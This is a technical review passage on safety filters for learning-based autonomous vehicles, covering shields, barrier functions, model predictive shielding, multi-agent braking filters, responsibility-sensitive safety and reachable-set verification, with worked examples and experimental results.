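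Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection filters in a 2023 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They trained five learning algorithms on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, with ten random seeds each. The quadrotor had to hold its position in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. All three filter types used the same precomputed set of safe states.

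The filtered runs stayed safe, but the unfiltered PPO and TD3 policies with continuous actions still had violation rates of 94% and 95% after training on the quadrotor. The table shows their average rewards when the program stored proposed actions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.16 |
| Replacement | −0.39 | −0.19 |
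| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The choice of filter also depends on the learning algorithm. Replacement had the best average across all five algorithms, but projection was best with this version of PPO and masking was best with TD3.

Projection also changed 47% of PPO's actions and 26% of TD3's, whereas replacement changed 23% and 12%. One reason is that projection puts the vehicle at the edge of the safe region, where fewer actions are permitted at the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the optimisation problem with no solution, so projection needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues found that part of their safe-set calculation took too much computation for larger systems. The quadrotor had six state variables, and just two cars in the model of Xu and colleagues have ten.

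Later experiments also found that filters reduce violations during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation in which a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone. With a shield, the delivery drone never crashed and learned in a fraction of the time it needed without one. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) found that unshielded learners kept violating the safety requirement throughout training, while shielded ones rarely did.

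*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two filters on a simulated car whose equations of motion were not available to the designers. One filter used a neural network to estimate danger, which greatly reduced violations during training but provided no guarantee. The other simulated the outcome of each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely, which made it provably valid for these tasks. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained with the comparison methods.

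Zero violations are harder to achieve in a more complicated simulator. Li, Wang and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps with a barrier filter and added up a score for safety violations. The total was 0.18 with SOAR-Flow, 0.85 with the next best method and 18.22 with the method that learned from value estimates alone. Their theorem guarantees safety only if the filter always finds a solution and the vehicle moves as predicted. Either assumption may have failed at times, or the simulator may have counted violations that the barriers did not cover.

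### Learning when the dynamics are partly unknown

A filter needs a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls, but part of that model may be unknown before training. One solution is to start in a small region that engineers have already verified as safe, use data to bound the model's error, and enlarge the region only where the vehicle would be safe despite the largest possible error.

Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 20 m on a test track. The engineers don't know exactly how well it brakes, only that it can brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at any speed and that its braking changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed.

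1. At 2.5 m/s², the car can stop within 20 m from any speed up to 10 m/s. This is the initial safe region.
2. The car tests its brakes at 5 m/s and measures 6 m/s², with a possible error of 0.2. Its braking at that speed is therefore at least 5.8 m/s².
3. At a higher speed v, its braking is at least 5.8 − 0.1(v − 5). At 14 m/s this gives 4.9 m/s², enough to stop in exactly 20 m, so the engineers raise the speed limit from 10 to 14 m/s.
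4. A test at 14 m/s measures 5.0 m/s², again with a possible error of 0.2. The new lower bound is 4.8, which is worse than the 4.9 already established, so the region does not grow.

Most practical methods use statistical bounds because measurements rarely have a known maximum error. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown quantity with a range of uncertainty that narrows near the data. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues cites Turchetta and colleagues (2016) and Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), who expanded a cautious initial region in this general way. It classifies these methods as probabilistic because they may occasionally miss an unsafe action.

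Model error weakens a barrier filter in the same way as the slack variable in the freeway controller. *Beyond Safe Execution* shows that if the true margin is at most ε smaller than predicted at each step, a vehicle that starts safe can end up at most ε/λ beyond the limit, provided the filter always finds a solution. As before, λ is the share of the margin that the vehicle may use up in one step. With λ = 0.2 and an error of up to 5 cm per step, the vehicle could end up 25 cm closer to an obstacle than the requirement allows, so engineers can add 25 cm to the required gap. If data later shows that the error is at most 2 cm, an extra 10 cm is enough, and the filter can permit more actions.

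Data alone cannot guarantee safety during learning. Two cars could behave identically in every test up to 10 m/s even if one has brakes that fail at 11 m/s. A learner with no prior knowledge could distinguish them only by trying 11 m/s. Assuming that braking changes gradually with speed rules out the faulty car, but someone has to justify that assumption. The learner also needs a known safe region before its first action.

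Prior knowledge can consist of several candidate models instead of a single exact one. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Fulton and Platzer that guarantees safety if at least one of the candidates is always correct. In traffic, the candidates would also have to cover the behaviour of other drivers, which can change after the engineers collect their data.

### Training on physical vehicles

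A mistaken assumption that would only spoil an experiment in simulation can hurt people when the vehicle is physical, so early experiments relied on a human driver for protection. In the 2018 experiment by Kendall and colleagues at the company Wayve, a car learned to follow a lane while a safety driver sat ready to take over. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes an on-vehicle system of this kind that used images from one camera. The policy earned reward for the distance driven before a takeover, so each takeover also gave the policy feedback that it had driven badly.

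Li and colleagues used human takeovers more directly in their 2025 experiment at Tianjin University. Their vehicle shared the campus roads with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the supervisor could take over by pressing a button, turning the steering wheel or using the pedals. The vehicle received no reward for progress. After each takeover, the program assigned +1 to the human's action and −1 to the policy's rejected action, then used value learning to extend these judgements to other situations.

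Takeovers became less frequent until about step 50,000, when more complex traffic caused a temporary increase. They were declining again by step 60,000. After training, the vehicle also completed a second route that it had not practised.

The protection depended on the supervisor noticing danger and reacting in time. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 14 m during a one-second delay. In the team's simulator, the car had about 32 collisions in 50,000 steps of training with a human supervisor, who controlled it for about 30% of those steps. It had 23 collisions when a human drove for the same number of steps. When the trained policy drove alone, it completed 83% of test drives and averaged 0.31 crashes per drive, so completing a route on campus is not strong evidence that the policy is safe.

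SOAR-Flow (2026) used a barrier filter to protect a physical uncrewed vehicle while it learned. A human first drove 24 demonstrations, passing an obstacle on the left in half and on the right in the rest. The vehicle then practised in two layouts, one with a demonstrated route blocked and the other with two obstacles that required a turn in each direction. The filter is the only protection the paper reports. It does not describe a safety driver or how bystanders were kept away.

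After training, the team switched off the barrier filter but kept the controller that steered the vehicle towards the policy's target points. The vehicle completed all 20 trials safely in each training layout, and 19 of 20 on a bend with two obstacles it had not practised. A conventional controller with the same type of barrier protection completed 17 of 20 on the bend and hit the second obstacle in one of its failures. The barrier equations therefore did not guarantee safety on the physical vehicle, even without a learned policy.

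Researchers have also used scaled vehicles, which do less damage in a collision. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues includes a 2023 study by Kochdumper and colleagues that tested a projection filter on a physical F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its tyres, brakes and sensors differ from those of a passenger car, so researchers cannot use the model errors measured on it to set safety margins on a public road.

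The experiments at Wayve and Tianjin each trained a single vehicle, so they do not show how well a filter protects several physical cars that are learning at once. In that setting, each car's behaviour can invalidate the data collected by the others.

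## Filters that always keep a safe stop available

A one-step barrier condition can let a car come so close to a lorry that even full braking cannot prevent a crash. Model predictive shielding avoids this by checking, before every action, that the car could still brake to a stop without crashing. Bastani (2019) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that this check keeps a vehicle safe whatever its learned policy proposes, as long as the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

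### One step forward, then a full stop

At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre, usually full braking, until the vehicle stands still.
3. If every predicted state is safe, the vehicle carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the first step of the backup manoeuvre.

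The policy makes a new proposal at the next step, so a car that starts braking does not have to stop completely.

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, a stationary lorry is 18 m ahead, and the policy keeps proposing to accelerate at 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of acceleration, the car would be 16.60 m from the lorry and would need 16.57 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action. After another 0.1 seconds, the car would be 15.18 m away and would need 16.80 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action and the car brakes at its full 6 m/s². If it keeps braking, it stops about 3 cm from the lorry.

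Unlike a precomputed shield, this filter checks only the state the car is about to enter. At 14 m/s, the check takes about 25 simulated steps. The filter can also handle road layouts the engineers never saw, because it adds obstacles to the simulation as the sensors detect them. If the check doesn't finish in time, the filter can treat it as failed and brake.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move sideways while balancing a pole. The policy had trained on runs of 200 steps, and over that length it kept the pole within the safety limit without the shield. Over 1,000 steps, almost every state the unshielded cart visited was unsafe, while the shielded cart stayed safe. In the shorter runs, the shielded cart travelled less far than the unshielded one. It barely moved when the only backup was to hold a pole that was already balanced, so a useful backup has to be able to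 take over while the cart is moving.

### Why the filter never runs out of safe actions

A state is recoverable if the backup manoeuvre, started there, passes only through safe states and ends with every vehicle stopped in a safe position. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, for braking, this means having enough distance to stop before the obstacle. The proof assumes that stopped vehicles remain safe while they stay stopped, and shows that if the state xₖ at step k is recoverable, so is the next state xₖ₊₁.

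- If the filter accepts the proposed action, xₖ₊₁ is recoverable because the filter has just checked it.
- If the filter rejects the action, the vehicle carries out the first step of the backup. Since xₖ is recoverable, the backup leads from it through safe states y₁, y₂, …, y_N to a standstill. The next state is y₁, and the rest of the same path leads safely from y₁ to a standstill. So xₖ₊₁ = y₁ is recoverable.

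A car parked in a safe position starts in a recoverable state. By induction, every later state is recoverable and therefore safe. The backup is also available at every step, so the filter is recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a safe action now, it will have one at every later step.

Bastani's proof needs no assumption about the policy, but it assumes that the vehicle's motion is known exactly, without random disturbances, and that the sensors locate every obstacle correctly. If the car in the example can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 19.6 m to stop from 14 m/s and hits the lorry. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to vehicles whose motion is partly random.

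### When driving on is safer than stopping

Suppose a car is approaching a junction that a lorry will cross in eight seconds. The car can still stop in time, but if it keeps its present speed for one more time step, braking would leave it stopped in the lorry's path. Model predictive shielding therefore makes it brake now, even though it could drive on and clear the junction in three seconds.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) attribute such needless interventions to the simulation always switching to the backup at a fixed moment. A method called gatekeeper also tries later moments. In this example, it would find that the car can drive on for three seconds and then brake safely on the far side.

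Kim and colleagues compared model predictive shielding with gatekeeper on a simulated five-lane road, using a conventional controller in place of a learned policy. The car's own lane was clear, but a moving vehicle in the next lane got in the way of the backup maneuver, a lane change. Model predictive shielding left the controller in charge only 67.5% of the time, while gatekeeper never overrode it. In another test, a robot had to shelter in a side pocket while an obstacle swept through a corridor. The robot reached its goal with gatekeeper, but with model predictive shielding it kept retreating to the pocket and never got there.

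The longer search in gatekeeper relies more on predictions of traffic. On the simulated road, gatekeeper searched up to 6 seconds ahead and then simulated a 3-second backup, so its predictions of other vehicles had to stay accurate for up to 9 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for model predictive shielding.

### Braking only the cars that need to brake

With several cars, the simplest approach is to treat the whole fleet as one large vehicle. If one car's action fails the check, every car brakes, however far it is from the danger. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, developed a multi-agent version that brakes fewer cars:

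1. Simulate one step in which every car follows its policy, then a full stop by all of them.
2. Switch each car whose own stop fails in this simulation to the backup.
3. Simulate again, because a car that now brakes may be in the way of another.
4. Repeat until every car can stop safely. If some stops still fail but there are no more cars to switch, make every car use the backup.

In one MAMPS example, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. MAMPS makes it brake, which puts it in the path of the robot on the right, so MAMPS makes that robot brake too. The robot on the left continues as planned.

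The induction proof still works because the fleet acts only on a combination that has passed the check, and the combination in which every car brakes always passes if the current state is recoverable. Sixteen cars have 65,536 combinations of policy and backup, but MAMPS needs at most 17 checks because each round switches at least one more car to its backup. MAMPS may miss a combination that would let more cars keep following their policies.

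Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS in simulation with three or four agents and three or four obstacles. With four of each, the learned policy alone kept agents safe less than half the time, even though its training had included a collision penalty. Both MAMPS and the version that brakes everyone prevented every collision, but agents reached their goals far more often with MAMPS, in many cases ten times as often. With three agents, MAMPS did almost as well on reaching goals as the policy without a filter, but with four it did much worse, probably because the agents got in each other's way and had to brake more.

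MAMPS also requires one computer to have every car's state and policy and to choose which cars brake. Each car must either follow its policy or brake fully. In *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead blend each robot's proposed action with its backup action. If a robot's proposed acceleration is 2 m/s² and its backup is −6 m/s², an equal blend gives −2 m/s². The filter uses the largest share of the proposed action that still leaves every robot able to stop. They tested it with up to 30 simulated robots and with five physical robots that steered and braked in different ways. Robots that interact, directly or through others, have to use the same blend, so a conflict between two of them can slow the whole group.

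### The smallest margin along the stop

Xu and colleagues combine the reserved stop with a barrier function, so the filter can make small corrections early. Their backup manoeuvre brakes each car as hard as possible while steering it towards the centre of its lane. The filter predicts this manoeuvre in 0.1-second steps until every car has stopped, which takes at most 26 steps from 50 km/h.

For each requirement e, such as the clearance between two cars, the filter calculates the margin hₑ at every predicted step. It uses the cars' rectangular outlines and the mapped lane boundaries. The smallest margin along the prediction is called the backup value:

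Bₑ(x) = the minimum of hₑ over predicted steps 1, 2, …, N

The filter then applies a barrier condition to this value instead of the present gap:

Bₑ(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)Bₑ(xₖ)

Suppose the car at 14 m/s is 20 m from the lorry and must stay at least 10 cm away. Full braking would use 16.33 m, so the backup value is 3.57 m. With λ = 0.5, the filter lets this value fall to no less than 1.78 m in one step. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds would reduce the value to 1.93 m, so the filter allows it. Accelerating for another 0.1 seconds would reduce the value to 0.28 m, below the new limit of 0.96 m, so the filter makes the car brake at about 1.9 m/s². Model predictive shielding would have allowed the second acceleration, because 0.28 m is still positive, but the car would have needed full braking one step later.

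If every car follows its backup, the cars stay on the paths already predicted, so no backup value falls. Full braking therefore meets the condition for every requirement at once whenever the backup values are at least zero, so the middle car in a queue cannot face one requirement to brake hard and another that forbids hard braking. With λ = 1, the condition is the same as the check in model predictive shielding.

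### Sharing the margin between two cars

Xu and colleagues let each car calculate its own correction, even though a backup value for two cars depends on both cars' actions. Each car broadcasts its state and route by radio once per step, which gives its neighbours enough information to predict its braking path.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the braking paths of two cars leave a margin of 2 m at their closest point. The condition requires 1 m to remain, so at that point the cars may use up 1 m between them by departing from their braking paths. Where the paths leave a margin of 5 m, the cars may use up 4 m. At predicted step t, this budget is

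ηₜ = dₜ − ε − (1 − λ)B

where dₜ is the distance between the two outlines, ε is the required clearance and B is the pair's backup value.

The car approaching the other gets the larger share of the budget. If one car's centre is 15 m behind the other's in the same lane, the rear car gets 81% and the front car 19%. An even split would waste much of the budget on the front car, which is moving away.

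The cars also have to measure their use of the budget consistently. Suppose two cars, treated as points, are side by side and 4 m apart, and each plans to move 3 m forward and 1 m closer to the other's lane. Each new position is 4.2 m from the other car's original position, so both plans seem to increase the distance, but if both cars carry them out, they end up only 2 m apart. Xu and colleagues avoid this mistake by measuring both movements along the same fixed direction, here straight across the road. Each car then uses 1 m of the budget, and the total is correct.

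The method rejects some safe combinations, because one car cannot use more than its share even if the other uses less. In return, the cars never need to exchange or negotiate their planned actions.

### Checking the answer before using it

The margins depend nonlinearly on steering and acceleration, so the filter first solves a simplified problem in which each condition is linear. The solution can violate the true conditions, so the filter reruns the braking prediction with it and checks every inequality, with a tolerance of 0.4 mm. If an inequality fails, the filter adds it to the problem and tries again, up to three times. If the check still fails, the car brakes.

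The simplified problem includes slack variables, as the freeway controller described earlier does. Slack weakened that controller's guarantee, but here it affects only the proposed solution, because the exact check allows no slack. An error in the optimisation can cause unnecessary braking but cannot let an unsafe action through.

The proof also requires every car to apply the filter and every broadcast to arrive reliably and without delay. If one car takes more than its share of a budget, the cars' combined movement can leave less than the required clearance. This can also happen if two cars use messages of different ages, because they may calculate different budgets.

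*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead trained policies with random message delays. The policies remained stable on physical vehicles, even when the delays differed from those in training. In dense traffic, a barrier filter had to correct 11.4% of actions with communication, compared with 18.7% without it. These results suggest that policies can learn to cope with delays, but do not extend the proof of Xu and colleagues to late messages.

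### Pre-training with the stop in the reward

Xu and colleagues tested their method at four stages of a policy's development. In the first, they used the backup value in the reward to penalize the policy whenever its proposed action would break the new condition, but no filter changed the action.

This penalty starts much earlier than one based on a one-step condition. For example, a car travelling at 14 m/s and 16 m from the lorry can no longer stop in time, but it still meets the one-step condition. The new reward penalises the policy at this point because the car's backup value is already negative, whereas a one-step penalty would not yet apply.

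With each of three safety rewards, the team trained five policies on a map of a roundabout and five on a map of an intersection, both in Aachen. They then tested the policies on both maps without a filter. The one-step reward came from *Beyond Safety Filtering*, earlier work by two members of the team.

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Cars reaching their goal per second, training map |
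|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Backup value | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

The one-step reward was little better than time to collision on the training map and worse on the unseen one. The backup value greatly reduced collisions on the training map, but there were still 0.05 per km, or one every 20 km. This count includes contact with lane boundaries, and a collision between two cars counts twice. Judging by the cars' speeds in training, the rate is based on seven counted collisions in about 140 km of driving.

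Lower speed may explain part of the improvement. By the end of training, policies with the new reward drove at 38–40% of the speed limit, compared with 47–51% for the others. The slower policies still got about as many cars to their goals, perhaps because fewer crashed on the way. Even these policies would have needed a filter on the unseen map.

### Eleven filters on the same unsafe policies

For the second stage, Xu and colleagues took ten policies that had completed only a fifth of their pre-training with the time-to-collision reward. These policies drove fast and crashed often. The team tested them with each of 11 filters on both maps, with three one-minute runs per policy and map, or 60 runs per filter.

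In the table, a run has lost its guarantee if, at any step, every car braking fully would have broken a safety requirement. A fallback is one step in which the filter switches a car to the backup. The rate is per 1,000 vehicle-steps, where one vehicle-step is one car driving for 0.1 seconds.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Cars reaching their goal per second |
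|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step, simplified lane position | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One-step, same outlines as the new filter | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, cars as discs | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.04 |
| One-step, smoothed outlines | 0.38 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, exact distances between convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
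| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| New filter with an even split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| New filter, centralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| New filter with rounded outlines | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| New filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

All five one-step filters allowed collisions, and every collision followed a step in which the filter's optimisation problem had no solution. Looking ahead to a full stop mattered more than modelling the cars' shape precisely. A one-step filter that used the new filter's car outlines still allowed 0.61 collisions per km, while the new filter had none even with rounded outlines.

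A collision count is not enough to judge a guarantee. The even split had no collisions, but in four runs the cars entered states from which joint braking would have broken a safety requirement, so the proof did not guarantee safety in those runs.

Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee in every run but used the backup about 20 times as often as the new filter. With 16 cars, that amounts to about ten times a second across the fleet, compared with once every two seconds for the new filter. Almost as many cars still reached their goals under shielding. In this test, the new filter's smaller corrections mainly made braking less abrupt and did little to improve traffic flow.

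As with the shields, the proof predicts zero collisions in a simulator that matches the filter's model. The test is stronger evidence about the competing filters, whose parameters the team also tuned. The new filter had no collisions with λ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Only the 0.1 setting noticeably reduced traffic flow, to 1.02 cars per second.

A central filter was no safer than separate filters and took 80.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 12.6 for separate filters. With 20 or more cars, the central filter took longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The separate filters averaged 8 milliseconds with 50 cars, assuming each car has its own processor. Each car considers only the vehicles it could reach before both have stopped, and cars in dense traffic can reach fewer others because they drive more slowly.

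### Fine-tuning without collisions

In the third stage, the team kept training the ten unsafe policies on each map, which gave 20 runs per method. Policies that trained with a filter also received an intervention penalty. The table compares collisions during this training with collisions afterwards, once the team had switched the filters off.

| Filter during fine-tuning | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
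|---|---|---|
| None, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| None, backup-value reward | 0.96 | About 0.04 |
| One-step, exact distances between convex shapes | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| New filter | 0 | 0.04 |

Without a filter, the policies initially had 0.89 collisions per km. The new filter and model predictive shielding each reduced this to 0.04, so the improvement does not depend on the new barrier condition. The fixed-horizon filter also prevented collisions during training, but it lost its safety guarantee in 19 of 20 runs.

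The policies became safer after fine-tuning with the new filter, and not simply by stopping. With no filter running, 1.02 cars per second reached their goals, up from 0.86 before fine-tuning. With the filter on, it changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7%, and fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

Each run used about 205,000 time steps, or 5.7 hours of simulated traffic. A fleet of 16 real cars could collect that much experience in a day, so collision-free fine-tuning on the road is conceivable if the assumptions hold there. The cars would still need the filter afterwards, because the remaining collision rate is 0.04 per km.

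### Replacing the drivers on a recorded roundabout

The fourth stage used drone recordings of human drivers at the Aachen roundabout. The team selected 112 periods with only cars and vans on the road, in which 1,264 vehicles drove a total of 115 km. In the simulation, a filtered policy replaced every human driver, and each vehicle entered at its recorded time and speed and followed its recorded route.

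No vehicles collided, and all of them reached the end of their routes. The median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles joined the ring. Only 2.0% of them stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% of the human-driven vehicles.

The policies saved time partly by entering gaps that human drivers leave. In one case, a car entered in front of a circulating vehicle, which had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The human driver had waited 5.4 seconds at the same point. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it allows any entry that leaves all the cars able to stop. The cars also knew each other's routes, whereas a human driver often has to guess whether a circulating car will leave the ring. A fleet that had to give way as the law requires might save less time.

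The ride was also rougher. Median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 3.66 m/s³, about four times the 0.94 m/s³ of human drivers. Neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

The absence of collisions over 115 km is weak evidence about crash rates, since human drivers average only one crash per 24,800 km even in San Francisco. The replay also doesn't test how the policies drive among people, because no human drivers remained on the simulated road.

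### From the simulator to the street

Xu and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on physical vehicles. An earlier experiment without the filter suggests that results could change substantially between simulation and real cars. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in the same simulation framework and transferred them to 1:18-scale cars. With five cars, collisions were frequent and people had to step in repeatedly, so the team used only three for the main tests.

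The small cars had motor delays and noisy sensors, and an overhead camera measured their positions with a delay. Each of these problems violates an assumption behind the filter's proof, and the simulator had none of them. The filter might have prevented many of the collisions, but its guarantee would not have applied. The cars also usually drove at less than 2 m/s, so even a successful test at this scale would reveal little about how tyres and brakes behave at 50 km/h.

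None of the four stages included pedestrians or cyclists. They do not keep to a share of a safety budget, and the filter cannot make them stop. A cyclist could ride into a stopped car, even though the filter would classify that car as safe.

Human drivers create a similar problem, because a stop that is safe among cooperating cars can cause a crash in mixed traffic. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven vehicles that brake automatically when they lose their radio connection. A driver close behind gets no warning and may not react in time. Suppose an automated car and a human driver 10 m behind it are both travelling at 14 m/s. If both brake equally hard but the driver starts one second later, the driver needs a gap of 14 m to avoid a collision. Fail-safe planning for mixed traffic therefore has to allow for a range of human reactions when it reserves a stop.

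## Human drivers, pedestrians and imperfect sensing

Xu and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to human drivers and pedestrians, who do not run the filter or announce their plans. Designers of automated cars for mixed traffic therefore need to assume something about what those people might do.

### Three assumptions about people

The most cautious assumption is that other road users may make any physically possible move. A standing pedestrian who can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction could be 1 m away after one second and 9 m away after three, enough to cross a two-lane road. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) warns that the area a pedestrian could reach can grow until it blocks the car's way. Guaranteeing safety under this assumption is no easier on motorways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car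 with others in front, behind and on both sides. The car cannot prevent one of them from hitting it, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by not driving.

Designers can instead assume that people move only in lawful or reasonable ways, or they can learn a forecast from recorded behaviour and add a margin for error.

| Assumption | What a proof can offer | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
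| Any physically possible move | No collision | Ordinary traffic, where often no action is safe |
| Lawful or reasonable moves | No collision that the car causes | A person who breaks the assumed rules |
| Moves close to a learned forecast | A stated chance that people stay within the margin | People who behave differently from those in the data |

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned the second assumption into formulas. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For a car behind another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

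d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 36.3 m.

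When the gap drops below d, the rear car has to respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The gap could be smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the proof shows that the formula keeps it positive at both moments. A similar formula covers sideways distance, and the car has to respond only when both distances are too short.

When the car has several neighbours, it calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the lowest. RSS never requires a car to speed up because another is approaching from behind, so the middle car in a queue cannot be required to brake and speed up at the same time, as it could be with a barrier function.

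Both the required gap and the proof depend on B. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap in the first example would be 81.5 m. If B is too low, the proof fails. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A follower that starts 56.5 m behind and responds only as strongly as the formula requires hits it at about 23 km/h.

### What "not at fault" leaves out

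Under RSS, the front driver is responsible for that crash. A pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop is also responsible for being hit, so the car may pass the crossing at normal speed. This is close to how people usually assign blame, but the pedestrian is still hurt, and a child is more likely than an adult to make that mistake.

In other crashes, nobody involved is clearly responsible. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s, and the front car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. The follower needs 45 m to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s². RSS lets the follower drive closer than that to the front car because the follower may assume that the front car is keeping its own safe distance. The front driver, who failed to keep that distance, has swerved clear, and the follower hits the stationary vehicle.

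Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision, and that a car that prepared for the worst everywhere would block traffic and confuse other drivers. RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision that would be another driver's fault if it can do so without causing a second accident. If every road user followed its rules, there would be no collisions, even with road users who were hidden from view.

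The duty to escape answers the criticism that RSS ignores other people's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee safety. It applies only if an escape exists, and the car plans that escape assuming the other driver will carry on as before. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, object that real drivers may not follow common-sense rules and that RSS is too loosely specified for a computer to check planned motions against it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, says its main purpose is to produce checkable conditions, but treats a full safety proof as unfinished work.

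### A standard for the assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set values such as B, because a company that chooses its own can use optimistic assumptions to justify shorter gaps. The engineering association IEEE took a step in this direction in April 2022 with its standard 2846, which lists, for a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers have to consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem with the question of whether developers should expect someone to jump sideways into the road at any moment.

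The standard does not prescribe a safety model, so developers can use it with RSS or other methods. They still have to choose suitable values, and IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) covers how to do this for a given scene, update the values as the scene changes and check the choice against the model's output. IEEE approved an amendment to the main standard in 2025.

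A developer who follows the standard has considered how hard the car ahead might brake. A reviewer can then challenge the assumed limit, but following the standard doesn't show that drivers stay within it. It also doesn't show that the car drives well enough overall, which some approval rules judge against a competent and careful human driver.

### Planning against every lawful move

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a method that checks each planned motion against everything other road users could lawfully do. It repeats these steps many times during a drive:

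1. For each road user, the software calculates every position that the person or vehicle could lawfully reach in the next few seconds, allowing for measurement errors. These positions form a reachable set. The calculation uses simple models that move more freely than real people and vehicles, which makes it fast and means that it includes too much rather than too little.
2. A planner of any kind, such as a learned policy, proposes a motion.
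3. The software finds the last point on this motion from which the car could still escape, and plans an escape from there by braking or swerving. The escape has to end in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If the car would stay clear of every reachable set throughout, it may start the proposed motion. Otherwise it keeps to the escape plan from the previous cycle.

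The old escape plan is still valid because it allowed for every lawful move that any road user could have made since. Model predictive shielding uses the same inductive argument, but with a single predicted path for each road user instead of a region.

A car travelling at 14 m/s stops in 2.3 seconds if it brakes at 6 m/s², but takes 4.7 seconds at 3 m/s², so the reachable sets have twice as long to spread. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off between making the emergency stop comfortable and keeping the car from often being too cautious.

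Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. The safety software took over and stopped the BMW just short of the foam car. In others, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a vehicle that cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian. However, the vehicle that cut in existed only in the BMW's software, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements.

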